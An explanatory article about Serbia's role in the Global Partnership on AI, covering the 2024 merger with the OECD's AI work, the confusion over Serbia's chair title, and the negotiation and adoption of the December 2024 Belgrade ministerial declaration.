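# Serbia's chairmanship of the Global Partnership on AI and the December 2024 Belgrade summit

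## What is the Global Partnership on AI, and was Serbia its chair in 2024?

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an intergovernmental body that promotes the responsible development and use of AI. Fifteen founding members launched it in June 2020, and it now has 46 member countries plus the European Union. Since July 2024 it has shared a single structure with the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich democracies. Serbia, which does not belong to the OECD, joined GPAI in 2022. It hosted the GPAI summit in Belgrade on 3 and 4 December 2024 and co-chaired GPAI with the Slovak Republic in 2025.

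India was GPAI's lead chair in 2024, while Serbia was the incoming chair, a lesser office. Serbian officials and news reports have often blurred the distinction between the two roles, and GPAI's own ministers once did so.

### Origins

Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and French President Emmanuel Macron proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018, around that year's summit of the G7 (a group of seven large, rich democracies). FCC Singapore's launch press release, *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, describes the later steps. Canada and France announced a mandate for the panel in December 2018. By August 2019, when G7 leaders acknowledged the project at Biarritz, it had become a "Global Partnership". In October 2019 Macron announced that it would have centres of expertise in Paris and Montreal and a secretariat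 at the OECD. G7 ministers agreed to the launch in May 2020.

The founders were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Slovenia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. In their *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they promised to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI" by supporting research and applied projects. They set up four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. They asked the experts to look first at how AI could help with COVID-19.

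China was not among them. The Quint, an Indian news site, reported at the launch that some saw the coalition as a way to counter China's growing influence. The founders used milder language, citing "shared democratic values".

### The OECD AI Principles

Those shared values came from the Recommendation on AI that the OECD adopted in 2019. The OECD gathers data, compares policies and drafts common standards for governments. The Recommendation's OECD AI Principles were the first intergovernmental standard on AI, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*.

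Five of the principles concern AI systems and the people who build and run them: inclusive growth and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. For example, people harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge the outcome, and developers should keep data and decisions traceable so that others can analyse what the system did. Five more items are advice to governments on research funding, digital infrastructure, regulation, skills and jobs, and international co-operation.

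Every GPAI member must accept these principles but does not have to belong to the OECD. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), its rulebook before the merger, a country that had not signed up to the OECD Recommendation could instead endorse the same principles, which GPAI had copied word for word into an annex. Six of GPAI's 29 members in early 2024 were outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Singapore and Serbia.

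Under the rulebook, GPAI membership also created no legally binding rights or obligations. GPAI would work on applying AI and putting the principles into practice "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy", and it would stay out of national defence. However, *Vucic* (2024), from the Serbian news agency Tanjug, described GPAI as an initiative to set global rules and standards for AI. GPAI's chair, the office Serbia won, presided over a programme of research projects and had no regulatory power.

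### Ministers, officials, experts and centres

Before the merger, GPAI kept governments and experts in separate bodies and joined them through a committee.

On the government side, the Council met in two forms. Ministers met once a year to admit members, approve the themes of the work and issue statements. Officials from every member met three times a year as the Executive Council, which set the budget, appointed experts and approved each project. Members voted only if somebody objected, and a decision then needed a two-thirds majority.

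The experts came from science, industry, trade unions, civil society and international organisations, and served as individuals for three-year terms. Each member could nominate up to three experts, and others could nominate themselves. The total could not exceed six times the number of members, or 174 people with 29 members. Together the experts formed the Multistakeholder Expert Group, and they proposed and carried out projects in smaller working groups. A Steering Committee with six government seats and six expert seats turned the proposals into a work plan for the officials to approve.

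Three Expert Support Centres, funded by their home countries, organised the experts' meetings, helped run projects and managed project money. They were CEIMIA in Montreal, the computing research institute Inria in Paris, and the communications research institute NICT in Tokyo, which joined later. The OECD-hosted secretariat served the ministers and officials, and the rulebook barred it from the technical substance of the experts' work.

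GPAI produced mostly reports, including an annual report from its expert group, along with some tools and datasets. Ministers meeting in Tokyo in November 2022 praised three strands of this work: pandemic response, climate change, and data trusts, in which a trustee looks after data on other people's behalf (GPAI, 2022). A year later they added sustainable agriculture as a priority. Each publication had to carry a disclaimer that GPAI was a separate entity from the OECD, though this later became outdated.

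### Three chairs at a time

Serbia held its role under GPAI's old system of chairs, in which three countries led the Council at once. Each year the members elected an incoming chair by simple majority. That country became lead chair the next year and outgoing chair the year after that, serving three years in all.

The lead chair ran the Council's meetings and was the members' main public representative. The other two were "support chairs". The incoming chair's only real task of its own was to propose the themes for the following year's work. Each of the three countries had a seat on the Steering Committee.

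The Tokyo ministers' declaration gives the line-up for 2022, GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) gives it for 2023, and the membership list in GPAI's *Community* gives it for 2024.

| Year | Outgoing chair | Lead chair | Incoming chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Canada | France | Japan |
| 2023 | France | Japan | India |
| 2024 | Japan | India | Serbia |

There is no row for 2025 because the merger with the OECD's AI work ended the rotation. Serbia's own steps were these:

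- **22 November 2022.** Ministers in Tokyo welcomed Serbia as a member, together with Argentina, Senegal and Türkiye.
- **7 March 2024.** President Aleksandar Vučić announced that Serbia would chair GPAI, as lead chair in the second of three years. The Executive Council met that same day, and the vote probably took place there. Serbia became incoming chair for the rest of 2024.
- **4 December 2024.** Jelena Begović, Serbia's minister of science, technological development and innovation, chaired the ministerial Council in Belgrade.
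- **2025.** Serbia co-chaired GPAI with the Slovak Republic.

Serbia was elected later than was usual for a GPAI chair. The members had chosen India as incoming chair for 2023 before that year began, but the ministers who met in New Delhi in December 2023 named no successor to India in their declaration. Serbia's election also came around the time that the Executive Council decided, at its meeting on 7 March, to pursue the merger. The plan that followed, which GPAI (2024) set out in a concept note in June, replaced the single lead chair with two co-chairs for 2025, so the office Serbia had been elected to no longer existed by the time its turn came.

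Under the same note, India and the Slovak Republic would co-chair the new Plenary, the main working body, for the rest of 2024. Serbia would chair one meeting, that of the Council in the last quarter of the year.

### Where the confusion comes from

On 3 December 2024, the day the summit opened, Begović's ministry (NITRA) wrote in *The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit opened in Belgrade* (2024) that "Serbia has assumed the GPAI presidency from India". The next day, Tanjug (2024) reported that Serbia "currently chairs the organisation". Either statement would lead a reader to conclude that Serbia was GPAI's chair in 2024.

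The three-year term had already caused confusion. In March, Begović correctly described it as one year each as incoming, lead and outgoing chair, but the Government of Serbia headlined the news *Serbia will chair GPAI for next three years*. In July, Ana Brnabić, speaker of the National Assembly, omitted this distinction when she told a public debate that Serbia had received the honour of chairing GPAI "in the next three years", as quoted in the National Assembly of Serbia's *National Assembly Speaker at Public Debate on 2024-2030 Artificial Intelligence Development Strategy* (2024).

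GPAI's own statements added to the confusion. In New Delhi in July 2024, its ministers welcomed Serbia's election as "Lead Chair of GPAI for 2024-25" (GPAI, 2024). Five months later in Belgrade, the ministers described themselves as meeting under the leadership of Serbia and the Slovak Republic "as GPAI Co-Chairs" (GPAI, 2024), although that title applied to 2025.

The ministry's wording has some merit. The rulebook gave the annual summit to the lead chair unless members agreed otherwise, but in practice the incoming chair's country had been hosting it. Japan hosted in Tokyo in 2022, when France was lead chair, and India hosted in New Delhi in December 2023, when Japan was lead chair. The summit worked as a handover, and "2024-25" may have meant a term running from one summit to the next. On that reading, Serbia took over in Belgrade with about four weeks of 2024 left.

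The formal record of the Belgrade Council, GPAI (2025), lists India, not Serbia, as "2024 GPAI Chair" and lists Serbia as "2025 GPAI co-Chair". It also records that Begović spoke of looking forward to co-chairing with the Slovak Republic in 2025. In a speech included in OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2024), OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann thanked Serbia for hosting "as incoming co-Chair" and thanked India and the Slovak Republic as the co-chairs.

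Serbia's own leaders sometimes made it equally clear that the chairmanship had not yet begun. In November, Begović spoke of hosting the summit "before assuming the GPAI co-chairmanship next year", according to NITRA's *Belgrade to host the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit in December* (2024). Opening the summit on the same day as the ministry's claim, Prime Minister Miloš Vučević said that Serbia "will assume" the chairmanship together with Slovakia, according to the Government of Serbia's *Serbia seeks best possible starting position in new industrial revolution*.

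The Government of Serbia's summary page for the event, *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2024), describes Serbia as "the incoming chair of GPAI in 2024", elected to be lead chair in 2025. Both the description and the election are correct, but Serbia actually served as co-chair in 2025.

### Serbia's candidacy

Serbia had been a member for only about sixteen months when it won the election. Brnabić, Begović and Vučić were the politicians most visible around its entry and chairmanship. Brnabić was prime minister when Serbia joined, and Vučić called the election "magnificent news for Serbia".

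Their case was that Serbia had started early. In 2019 the government adopted a national AI strategy for 2020 to 2025, which Vučević called the first in Southeast Europe and the 26th in the world. An AI research institute followed in Novi Sad in 2021. The state also bought a supercomputer, which it keeps at its data centre in Kragujevac and offers free to universities, research institutes and start-ups in its science parks. Brnabić said in July 2024 that 35 institutions and 33 start-ups had access to it and that it was running near capacity. She credited the strategy and the work that came out of it with getting Serbia into GPAI.

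These were modest but real assets for a country of Serbia's size. The supercomputer had 32 graphics processors, according to an interview with Mihailo Jovanović, head of the government's IT office, in the magazine supplement *Digitalisation 2024* (2024). In the same publication, an interviewer told Begović that only 15 per cent of the Serbian companies in a recent study used AI tools, and that 36 per cent did not use AI or see a need for it. She replied that the figures were unsurprising at this stage of the country's digital transformation. Serbia's claim was much stronger on public policy than on industry, which suited GPAI reasonably well. When Serbia joined, the government's *Serbia becomes member of Global Partnership for Artificial Intelligence* gave the membership criteria as progress in developing AI and a commitment to developing it responsibly.

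The reasons for Serbia's election are less clear than those for its admission. The ministers in New Delhi welcomed the result without giving any reasons. A plausible motive is their December 2023 commitment to a more diverse membership, with a particular focus on low and middle-income countries, since Serbia was a middle-income country outside the OECD. Few governments may also have wanted the post, because its holder would normally have to organise a summit.

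## How and why was GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work?

GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024, after its members failed to agree on how to keep their secretariat running. The OECD hosted the secretariat in Paris under a memorandum of understanding with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. The members spent 2023 negotiating a replacement without success, and a six-month extension gave them until 30 June 2024 to find another arrangement.

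Their solution is in the concept note that GPAI's secretariat completed on 26 June 2024. The secretariat did not explain in the note why the talks had failed.

### From the failed talks to New Delhi

At the December 2023 summit, members agreed to set up a small working group on GPAI's future. Eighteen joined at first, and the group met five times between January and May 2024. On 7 March it offered the Executive Council two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or form a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. The council chose the joint body.

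The deadline probably favored the merger, because to stay separate GPAI would have had to find a new host for its secretariat in under four months. The officials' priorities for the joint body were to keep GPAI's name and identity, include a broad range of countries, serve its members, and make it easy to work with experts.

On 4 June the officials approved a draft on condition that the secretariat clarify the role of the three Expert Support Centres. One member, which the secretariat did not name, then asked for clearer wording on equality between members and on control of the budget. The officials approved the final text on 26 June and gave ministers two days to comment in writing, with silence counting as consent. That left two days before the extension ran out.

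GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi on 3 July, with India in the chair. Begović spoke for Serbia as incoming chair. In their declaration, the ministers announced "an integrated partnership with the OECD" and attached the concept note as an annex.

Indian accounts gave India much of the credit. The Ministry of Electronics & IT's *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council* (2024) presented the consensus as proof of India's leadership in the global debate on AI. Firstpost's *US, France, Canada, UK, Korea, and others back India's bid* (2024) went further and described a plan to make GPAI "the global AI regulator" and to reach 65 countries by the following February. GPAI gained no regulatory powers from the merger, and it still has only 46 member countries.

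### The new bodies

The merged GPAI has three governing bodies, a community of experts and a secretariat at the OECD.

The Plenary does most of the governing. All members sit on it and approve the work programme, the budget, new members and publications. It meets at least twice a year and decides by consensus, either at meetings or in writing between them. A single member can now block a decision, whereas under the old rules a two-thirds majority could overrule an objector. Business, trade unions, civil society, technical specialists, the three support centres and the co-chairs of the expert working groups attend as observers, who can speak but not take part in decisions.

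The **Steering Group** prepares decisions for the Plenary but does not make them. It consists of interested governments, the EU and representatives of the same outside groups, and was due to meet about once a month. For the rest of 2024, the government seats went to the countries on GPAI's old Steering Committee and to the leadership of the OECD's working party on AI governance. That made fifteen countries and the EU. Of those countries, only India and Serbia were outside the OECD.

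The **Council** is still the ministers' meeting, normally held once a year. Ministers set the general direction and endorse the Plenary's decisions, including decisions on new members, which ministers used to make themselves.

The expert community combines GPAI's Multistakeholder Expert Group with the OECD's own network, ONE AI. GPAI had about 150 experts before the merger (CEIMIA, *Activity Report*, 2025), and the combined community has more than 500 (OECD, *About our work, partnerships and governance*). Members nominate experts, and the secretariat can invite others to improve the balance of disciplines, regions and sexes. The plan dropped the old three-year terms and made no provision for experts to nominate themselves.

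The **secretariat** gained the most. Once barred from the substance of the experts' work, it now drafts the reports. A report earns the GPAI label in five steps:

1. The secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts, on a subject from the work programme.
2. The Steering Group comments on the outline, and then the Plenary does.
3. The secretariat writes the full report in consultation with the experts.
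4. The Plenary approves the report and declassifies it, which clears it for publication.
5. The report appears on a GPAI page hosted by the OECD, with both organisations' logos.

Experts and support centres can also run projects outside the work programme. These carry a separate "affiliated" brand to distinguish them from work that governments have approved. The experts must find funding elsewhere, and must first notify the members and give them three weeks to comment. The Tokyo centre appears to have used this route in 2025 for a "GPAI-associated" workshop, described in the OECD's *Advancing human-centric AI*, where experts from several countries designed projects together.

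### Equal footing

GPAI's six members from outside the OECD had reason to fear second-class status in a body the OECD would run. The concept note therefore promised "equal footing", with no distinction between members in any aspect of the partnership's operation, including its work programme, governance and admissions. Nationals of all members would also become eligible for jobs in the secretariat.

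Brazil, Argentina and Serbia have the same say in GPAI as Germany or Japan, which is unusual for the OECD. Under the *Participation Plan* for the OECD's Public Governance Committee, even candidates for OECD membership, such as Brazil and Argentina, can join most discussions but take no part in decisions. Serbia has a lower status in that committee, as an "invitee" to a handful of working parties and projects, which may ask it to attend particular meetings or agenda items.

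The equality is limited, though, because GPAI operates under the OECD's rules of procedure and financial regulations. GPAI's members approve its budget, but that budget then becomes part of the overall OECD budget, which the OECD's members adopt, so Serbia has no vote at that stage.

### Who belongs and how countries join

The merged body began with 44 countries, which the OECD lists as its 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The European Union also takes part, under a protocol to the OECD's founding convention, but does not count towards the 44.

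The merger increased GPAI's membership from 28 countries to 44, excluding the EU. Official statements, such as one from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, often describe this as growth from 29 countries to 44, but they count the EU only in the first figure. The sixteen new countries were all OECD members, so the merger itself added no developing countries from outside the OECD, although ministers had promised in December 2023 to focus on low and middle-income countries. The share of non-OECD countries fell from six in 28 to six in 44.

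New members have to meet three conditions. According to OECD, a country must:

- adhere to the OECD Recommendation on AI;
- show that it actively promotes responsible AI "grounded in human rights", at home and abroad;
- be able to nominate experts who know the subject.

A country first writes to the secretariat, which may then invite it to fill in an application form and attend meetings while members consider its case. If no member objects, the country and the OECD exchange letters to complete the admission. Malta and Saudi Arabia have joined this way, and ministers welcomed both in February 2026 (GPAI, 2026). Saudi Arabia's admission suggests that members do not interpret the human rights condition very strictly.

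### Who pays

Before the merger, each member paid EUR 54,000 a year towards GPAI's secretariat. The concept note proposed that the OECD's core budget, to which all OECD countries contribute, cover most of the cost. Members that don't contribute to that budget would pay an annual fee, initially EUR 20,000.

The fee appears to have been adopted as proposed, since the OECD now asks new members to commit to paying exactly that amount each year. Serbia presumably pays the same, because a different rate would seem inconsistent with equal footing. If so, Serbia saves EUR 34,000 a year.

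The change also made GPAI financially dependent on the OECD. The old contributions came to almost EUR 1.6 million a year if all 29 members paid in full, while the six new fees of EUR 20,000 come to EUR 120,000.

Neither the fee nor the regular budget covers the annual Council meeting. The chairing country is expected to pay for it, whether it holds the meeting at home or at the OECD in Paris. Other members can contribute voluntarily.

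### How Serbia kept its turn

Under the new system, the Plenary chooses a chair or two co-chairs by consensus each year to preside over the Plenary, the Steering Group and the Council. The concept note included transitional rules so that countries already in line to chair, such as Serbia, would not lose out.

For the rest of 2024, India and the Slovak Republic co-chaired the Plenary, India as GPAI's lead chair and the Slovak Republic as chair of the OECD's working party on AI governance. Under the rules, Serbia chaired the year-end ministerial Council in Belgrade, although it did not yet chair GPAI.

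The note gave Serbia one of the two co-chair seats for 2025 and left the Plenary to fill the other at its autumn meeting. Emerj's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* confirms that the meeting took place at the OECD in Paris in November 2024. The second seat went to the Slovak Republic. Serbia had to share a chairmanship it had expected to hold alone, but the body now had sixteen more countries.

The normal rules have applied since then, with some flexibility. Singapore and South Korea co-chaired the Council's February 2026 meeting, but India hosted it alongside its own AI summit.

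### Was the merger a good idea?

The official reason for the merger was efficiency. Governments were launching many AI initiatives that might overlap or conflict, and a joint body would reduce "costs and duplication", according to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. GPAI and the OECD were certainly duplicating some work. GPAI had a working group on data governance while the OECD had an expert group on AI data and privacy, and GPAI had a group on responsible AI while the OECD had one on AI risk and accountability.

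*A new institution for governing AI* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, was more critical of the old GPAI and traced its troubles to its design. Canada and France had wanted an independent institution under their own leadership, and their centres in Montreal and Paris organised the substantive work, so other members felt little ownership of it. Governments also found it nearly impossible to fund centres that belonged to other governments. Funding was uncertain, staff left often, and the early momentum faded.

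Brookings thought the most basic problem was a confused mission. Many experts joined GPAI expecting to help make international AI policy, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would do that elsewhere and that GPAI should supply practical tools. The experts grew frustrated and produced little of use, while the OECD's own network worked on a definition of AI, a classification of AI systems and a way to track AI incidents. Brookings expected the merger to bring stable funding and a direct way for GPAI's work to inform OECD policy recommendations.

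The argument about money is convincing for the experts' projects but weaker for the secretariat. By 2022 GPAI's rules already called for members to fund the secretariat in equal shares. The secretariat's immediate problem in 2024 was that its hosting agreement was running out.

The main worry about the merger was that GPAI would lose its independence. No government blocked it for that reason, but members' statements show some unease. In December 2023 ministers had promised to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity", and they repeated the phrase in the New Delhi declaration that announced the merger. In March the officials had put GPAI's identity and brand first among their priorities, and the unnamed member's request in June concerned equality and the budget.

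They had some grounds for concern. GPAI kept its name, and the consensus rule gave its non-OECD members strong protection. But it gave up its separate rulebook and most of its separate funding, and OECD staff now draft its reports. Outsiders soon began to treat it as part of the OECD. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources described the merger as a decision to "integrate GPAI into the OECD structure", and the EU Fundamental Rights Agency's *OECD Global Partnership on AI plenary* (2024) called it "the OECD's Global Partnership on AI".

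The experts also lost some formal power. The chair of their group had co-chaired the old Steering Committee, where a contested decision needed eight of the twelve votes, so the six governments could not pass one without at least two experts. Officials still had final say over the work plan, so the experts could shape and delay decisions more than make them. The new Steering Group has nothing to vote on. In return, the experts gained a regular place in the Plenary, where governments make the decisions. That may be a good exchange for those who had joined GPAI to influence policy, but it is a worse one for those who wanted to run their own projects, which now need outside money and carry a lesser label.

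Ministers called the merger a success in February 2026, though they were judging their own decision. GPAI's list of the projects they singled out gives a better idea of the balance between the two sides. It included two OECD.AI products (a tracker of AI policies and a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI) and work on agriculture, which GPAI's ministers had made a priority before the merger.

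## What happened in Belgrade, and what does the declaration say?

More than 1,000 people attended the GPAI summit on 3 and 4 December 2024 at the Palace of Serbia, a government building in Belgrade. Most of it was a conference, with panels on subjects from regulation to driverless cars. On the second day, GPAI's ministerial Council met separately and agreed on the text of the Belgrade Declaration, a short, non-binding statement about GPAI's future work and membership. Members completed its adoption later that month, after the EU had finished its approval procedure.

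### Two days at the Palace of Serbia

The National Assembly, the government, Begović's ministry, the government's IT office and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) organised the summit together. The Government of Serbia also credits President Vučić and the OECD with supporting it.

Vučević, Brnabić and Cormann gave the opening speeches. Four more were due to follow, according to the OECD's *Official Opening of the Ministerial Summit* (2024): Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology; Ivan Ivančin, a Slovak state secretary; Jitin Prasada, India's minister of state for electronics and IT; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.

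Cormann used his speech, which the OECD published, to set out four priorities for GPAI, each with a product attached:

- help for countries writing AI policies, through a toolkit for putting the OECD AI Principles into practice;
- measurement of countries' AI capacity, through an index and a database of public cloud computing resources;
- AI safety, through a common framework for reporting incidents and hazards;
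- the environmental impact of AI, through a technical standard for measuring it.

On safety, he reported that incidents and hazards involving generative AI had risen 53-fold since late 2022. The OECD bases that count on reports in reputable news outlets, so it would rise with press interest in the technology as well as with actual harm.

Begović, Prasada, the French secretary of state Clara Chappaz and the OECD's deputy head, Ulrik Vestergaard Knudsen, then took part in a ministerial panel on the role of governments. Begović argued for public investment in research and development, according to Energetski portal's *The Role of Government and Education in Artificial Intelligence Development*. Prasada promoted India's $1.2 billion national AI programme at the summit and expressed confidence in Serbia and Slovakia as the next co-chairs, according to IndiaAI's *India's Vision for AI*.

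The second day was busier. The OECD's *Event Programme* (2024) lists panels in the main hall on jobs in emerging markets, regulation, public-sector data, retraining and AI risks, and sessions in smaller halls on medical diagnostics, media, farming and autonomous vehicles. Serbia also scheduled two fifteen-minute slots after lunch to present Expo 2027, the international exhibition it is due to host in Belgrade, and the Bio4 Campus, its biotechnology project.

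The ministers missed some of the most relevant discussion because of the timetable. The OECD's *All sessions* (2024) shows that the panel on what governments had learned from regulating AI ran at the same time as the Council meeting. So did a UNDP panel where the French and Canadian ambassadors and the British deputy ambassador spoke about international co-operation. UNDP's *The Role of International Cooperation in the Responsible Use of AI* (2024) quotes its representative in Serbia, Yakup Beris, as saying that only three in ten civil servants feel confident using AI tools.

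One session, "Moving into 2025", was devoted to the merger. Serbia moderated a discussion among India, Slovakia, the OECD and the heads of the three Expert Support Centres, according to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Report on Participation in the GPAI Serbia Summit 2024* (2024). The Tokyo centre, then about five months old, also presented a safety project at the summit that spans GPAI's working groups.

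### How many people and countries came?

Published attendance figures for the summit range from 500 to 1,200, but the lowest was a forecast. In its advance notice, NITRA expected over 500 international experts. The OECD's event page, *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit 2024* (2024), at first advertised "500+" attendees, which the OECD later raised to "1200+". The GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center also reported over 1,200. On the opening day, NITRA reported more than 130 delegates and 1,000 experts.

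A total of 1,000 to 1,200 attendees therefore seems about right, but most were probably not experts, since both versions of the OECD's page advertised only "100+" experts. According to the Government of Serbia's *Serbia dedicated partner in advancement, application of artificial intelligence*, Begović herself referred more loosely at the close to over 1,000 participants, including industry leaders, academics and government representatives.

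Sources disagree on how many countries took part. In Tanjug's *Begovic* (2024), the minister said that all 45 countries attending the ministerial meeting had agreed to the declaration. She was probably counting GPAI's 44 member countries and the EU, and the Tokyo centre's report also records all of them as attending. However, the annex to the Council record, published by GPAI, lists heads of delegation from only 36 countries, plus the EU. Five of the 36 took part online: Ireland, Senegal, Singapore, South Korea and Türkiye. Austria, Chile, Costa Rica, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, New Zealand and Spain are not on the list.

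Those eight countries may still have had people at the summit. The annex lists only confirmed heads of delegation at a single meeting, and the summit was much larger. Singapore's head of delegation joined the Council online, for example, but the summit programme listed the director of AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme, as a speaker in the main hall. Even Kazakhstan, which is not a GPAI member, had a first vice-minister on the regulation panel. Begović's figure could be right for the summit as a whole, but the official record does not support it for the Council.

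All six non-OECD members had a head of delegation at the Council, a higher proportion than among the OECD countries.

Several heads of delegation at the Ministerial Council were not full ministers. Begović and Portugal's Ana Margarida Balseiro Lopes, the minister of youth and modernisation, were. India and France sent junior ministers, Greece a deputy minister, Slovakia a state secretary and Japan a vice-minister. The annex gives no job titles for the others, but it puts "H.E.", an honorific used for both ministers and ambassadors, before 25 of the 36 names. Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom were among the eleven countries whose heads of delegation did not have it, which suggests that they sent officials.

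UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency) and the outside bodies that represent business, trade unions and technical specialists at the OECD also sent representatives. The annex lists nobody from the equivalent body for civil society.

### The text

The declaration consists of ten introductory clauses and seven operative ones. GPAI published it under the date of 4 December 2024.

After reaffirming their shared values, ministers recalled the decision to bring OECD and GPAI countries together "on equal footing" and confirmed that the merged body's official name was GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty". Cormann had called it "the Integrated Partnership" throughout his opening speech the day before, and the Tokyo centre was using the name "GPAI 2.0".

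The main operative clause is a list of topics on which GPAI will gather evidence and develop good practice:

- employment and labour;
- data governance, protection and privacy;
- intellectual property;
- identifying and reducing risks;
- environmental impacts;
- sustainable agriculture;
- biotechnology;
- ways to close AI divides between countries.

Much of this was already on GPAI's agenda. It had working groups on data and the future of work, and its ministers had made agriculture a priority in 2023. Biotechnology looks like Serbia's contribution, given the Bio4 Campus and the summit's session on biotech diagnostics, although the Council record does not show who proposed it.

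The clause on AI divides is the most detailed. It covers infrastructure, data, resources, equality, gender and the barriers that people with disabilities face. Ministers also supported sharing information about GPAI's work so that "all nations" could benefit from it. Publishing reports is a cheap way to help poorer countries, but it doesn't provide computers, data or trained staff, and ministers offered nothing towards those.

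Ministers looked forward to welcoming new member countries, "including developing and emerging economies", that share a commitment to the OECD AI Principles. They also promised to contribute to the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and to meet again in Bratislava.

None of these clauses has a deadline, a budget or a way of checking whether anyone has acted on it, and governments that ignored the declaration would face no consequences. Ministers use verbs of encouragement: "affirm", "support", "acknowledge" and "look forward". The only date in the operative clauses is the Paris summit's, which France was already organising.

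The Belgrade declaration is non-binding, which is normal for a ministerial statement, and GPAI's earlier rules had also kept the partnership away from binding obligations. It is fairer to compare it with the declaration GPAI ministers issued in New Delhi five months earlier, which was also non-binding but more specific about risk.

| Subject | New Delhi, July 2024 | Belgrade, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
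| Advanced AI systems | Named as a particular source of risk | No mention |
| Specific harms | Malicious use, disinformation, bias, threats to children's wellbeing and others | General references to risk |
| UNESCO's ethics recommendation | Reaffirmed | No mention |
| Other AI initiatives | The G7's Hiroshima process, the Council of Europe, and the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits | The Paris summit only |
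| New members | "Particular focus on low and middle-income countries" | "Including developing and emerging economies" |
| Topics for GPAI's work | No list | Eight topics |

The loss of the passage on advanced AI is the most important of these changes. In Belgrade, ministers still promised to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and put risk on the list of topics. But they no longer treated the most capable systems as a distinct problem, even though Cormann had made safety one of his four priorities and the programme had a panel on AI risks. The Council record gives no reason for the omission. The text may have had to be blander because any of 44 countries could block it, whereas GPAI previously had 28 members. Or ministers may have seen no need to repeat what they had said in July.

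The declaration contains no mechanisms for regulating AI and does not use the word "regulation", although Serbian officials described it in those terms. On 4 December the Government of Serbia's *Belgrade Declaration receives full support* gave the declaration's topic as the regulation of AI. After its adoption Begović told Tanjug, in *Belgrade Ministerial Declaration on AI officially adopted* (2024), that it insisted on mechanisms for regulating AI "legally and ethically in the future". Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources more accurately described the declaration as a sign of members' commitment to the OECD AI Principles, but went too far in adding that members' support would "make sure" the world shared the benefits of AI.

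### What the delegations disagreed about

Delegations had done most of the negotiating before the Council met on 4 December. The session lasted two and a half hours, and the declaration was the fourth of five agenda items. GPAI's record of the session shows only the disputes that remained.

One change, deleting "we" from the start of each sentence, was trivial. A member had asked for it, and Begović, who was chairing, accepted it as a matter of grammar.

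A more serious suggestion was to refer to UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. UNESCO's member states adopted it in 2021, and it covers many of the same topics as the OECD AI Principles, with more on culture, the environment and the interests of poorer countries. GPAI's ministers had reaffirmed both texts in July. Begović replied that the membership was "not fully aligned" on including the reference, and proposed keeping the negotiated draft. She added that working with UNESCO remained important to GPAI, whose guests at the meeting included a UNESCO representative.

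The record does not show which countries objected. The merger may help explain the change, because sixteen countries had joined since July and a single objector could now keep the reference out.

Another delegation, also unnamed, submitted a written reservation about the word "gender". It said it would interpret the term as defined in Article 7(3) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. That article defines gender as the two sexes, male and female, "within the context of society". The reservation let the delegation accept the declaration without endorsing a broader meaning. It did not change the text, where the word appears once, in the list of AI divides.

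All delegations supported the final draft, but one asked for more time to complete its internal approvals. Begović proposed that the declaration count as adopted once every delegation had finished its procedures, after which the secretariat would notify members and publish it. The others agreed. On 4 December, then, the members agreed only on the wording, although the summit programme had described the session as the "adoption of the declaration" and the Tokyo centre reported it that way.

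### Adoption

The delegation that needed more time was almost certainly the EU. Begović told reporters the same afternoon that the EU still had an administrative procedure to complete by the end of the year.

The EU takes part in GPAI separately from its member states, so those states had to authorise its approval of the declaration. The declaration went before a working party of national officials on 10 December, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Ministerial Declaration of the Summit of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). On 18 December the member states' ambassadors in Brussels chose to decide by written procedure. The Council of the European Union's *Written procedure to approve the Ministerial Declaration of the Summit* (2024), issued that day, gave each government until noon on 19 December to answer yes or no. It classed the declaration as a "non-binding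 instrument". Governments could attach statements but could not change the wording at this stage.

The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2024) records that all 27 EU member states voted in favour. Eighteen of them had already supported the text in Belgrade, where they had heads of delegation at the Partnership's Council and every delegation backed it.

According to the Government of Serbia, Begović's ministry announced on 26 December that all 44 member countries and the EU had consented to the declaration. If the EU was the last to consent, then under the procedure agreed in Belgrade, the declaration was adopted on 19 December or shortly afterwards.

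### Projects and new members by 2026

According to the co-chairs' summary (GPAI, 2026), ministers at the GPAI Council meeting in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 praised GPAI for linking research to AI policy, "guided by the 2024 GPAI Belgrade Declaration".

The co-chairs' citation of the Belgrade text is fairly weak evidence of its influence, because it is the latest entry in the OECD's *GPAI Declarations* and so was the obvious one to cite. The co-chairs also did not say which projects it had guided.

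The projects that ministers singled out in New Delhi only partly match the declaration. Both include agriculture, and an AI Policy Toolkit, which GPAI is developing with countries outside its membership, fits the declaration's aim of narrowing AI divides. But Cormann had already announced a toolkit in his opening speech, before the Council discussed the declaration. He had also announced a database of computing resources, and the 2026 projects include live data on computing capacity.

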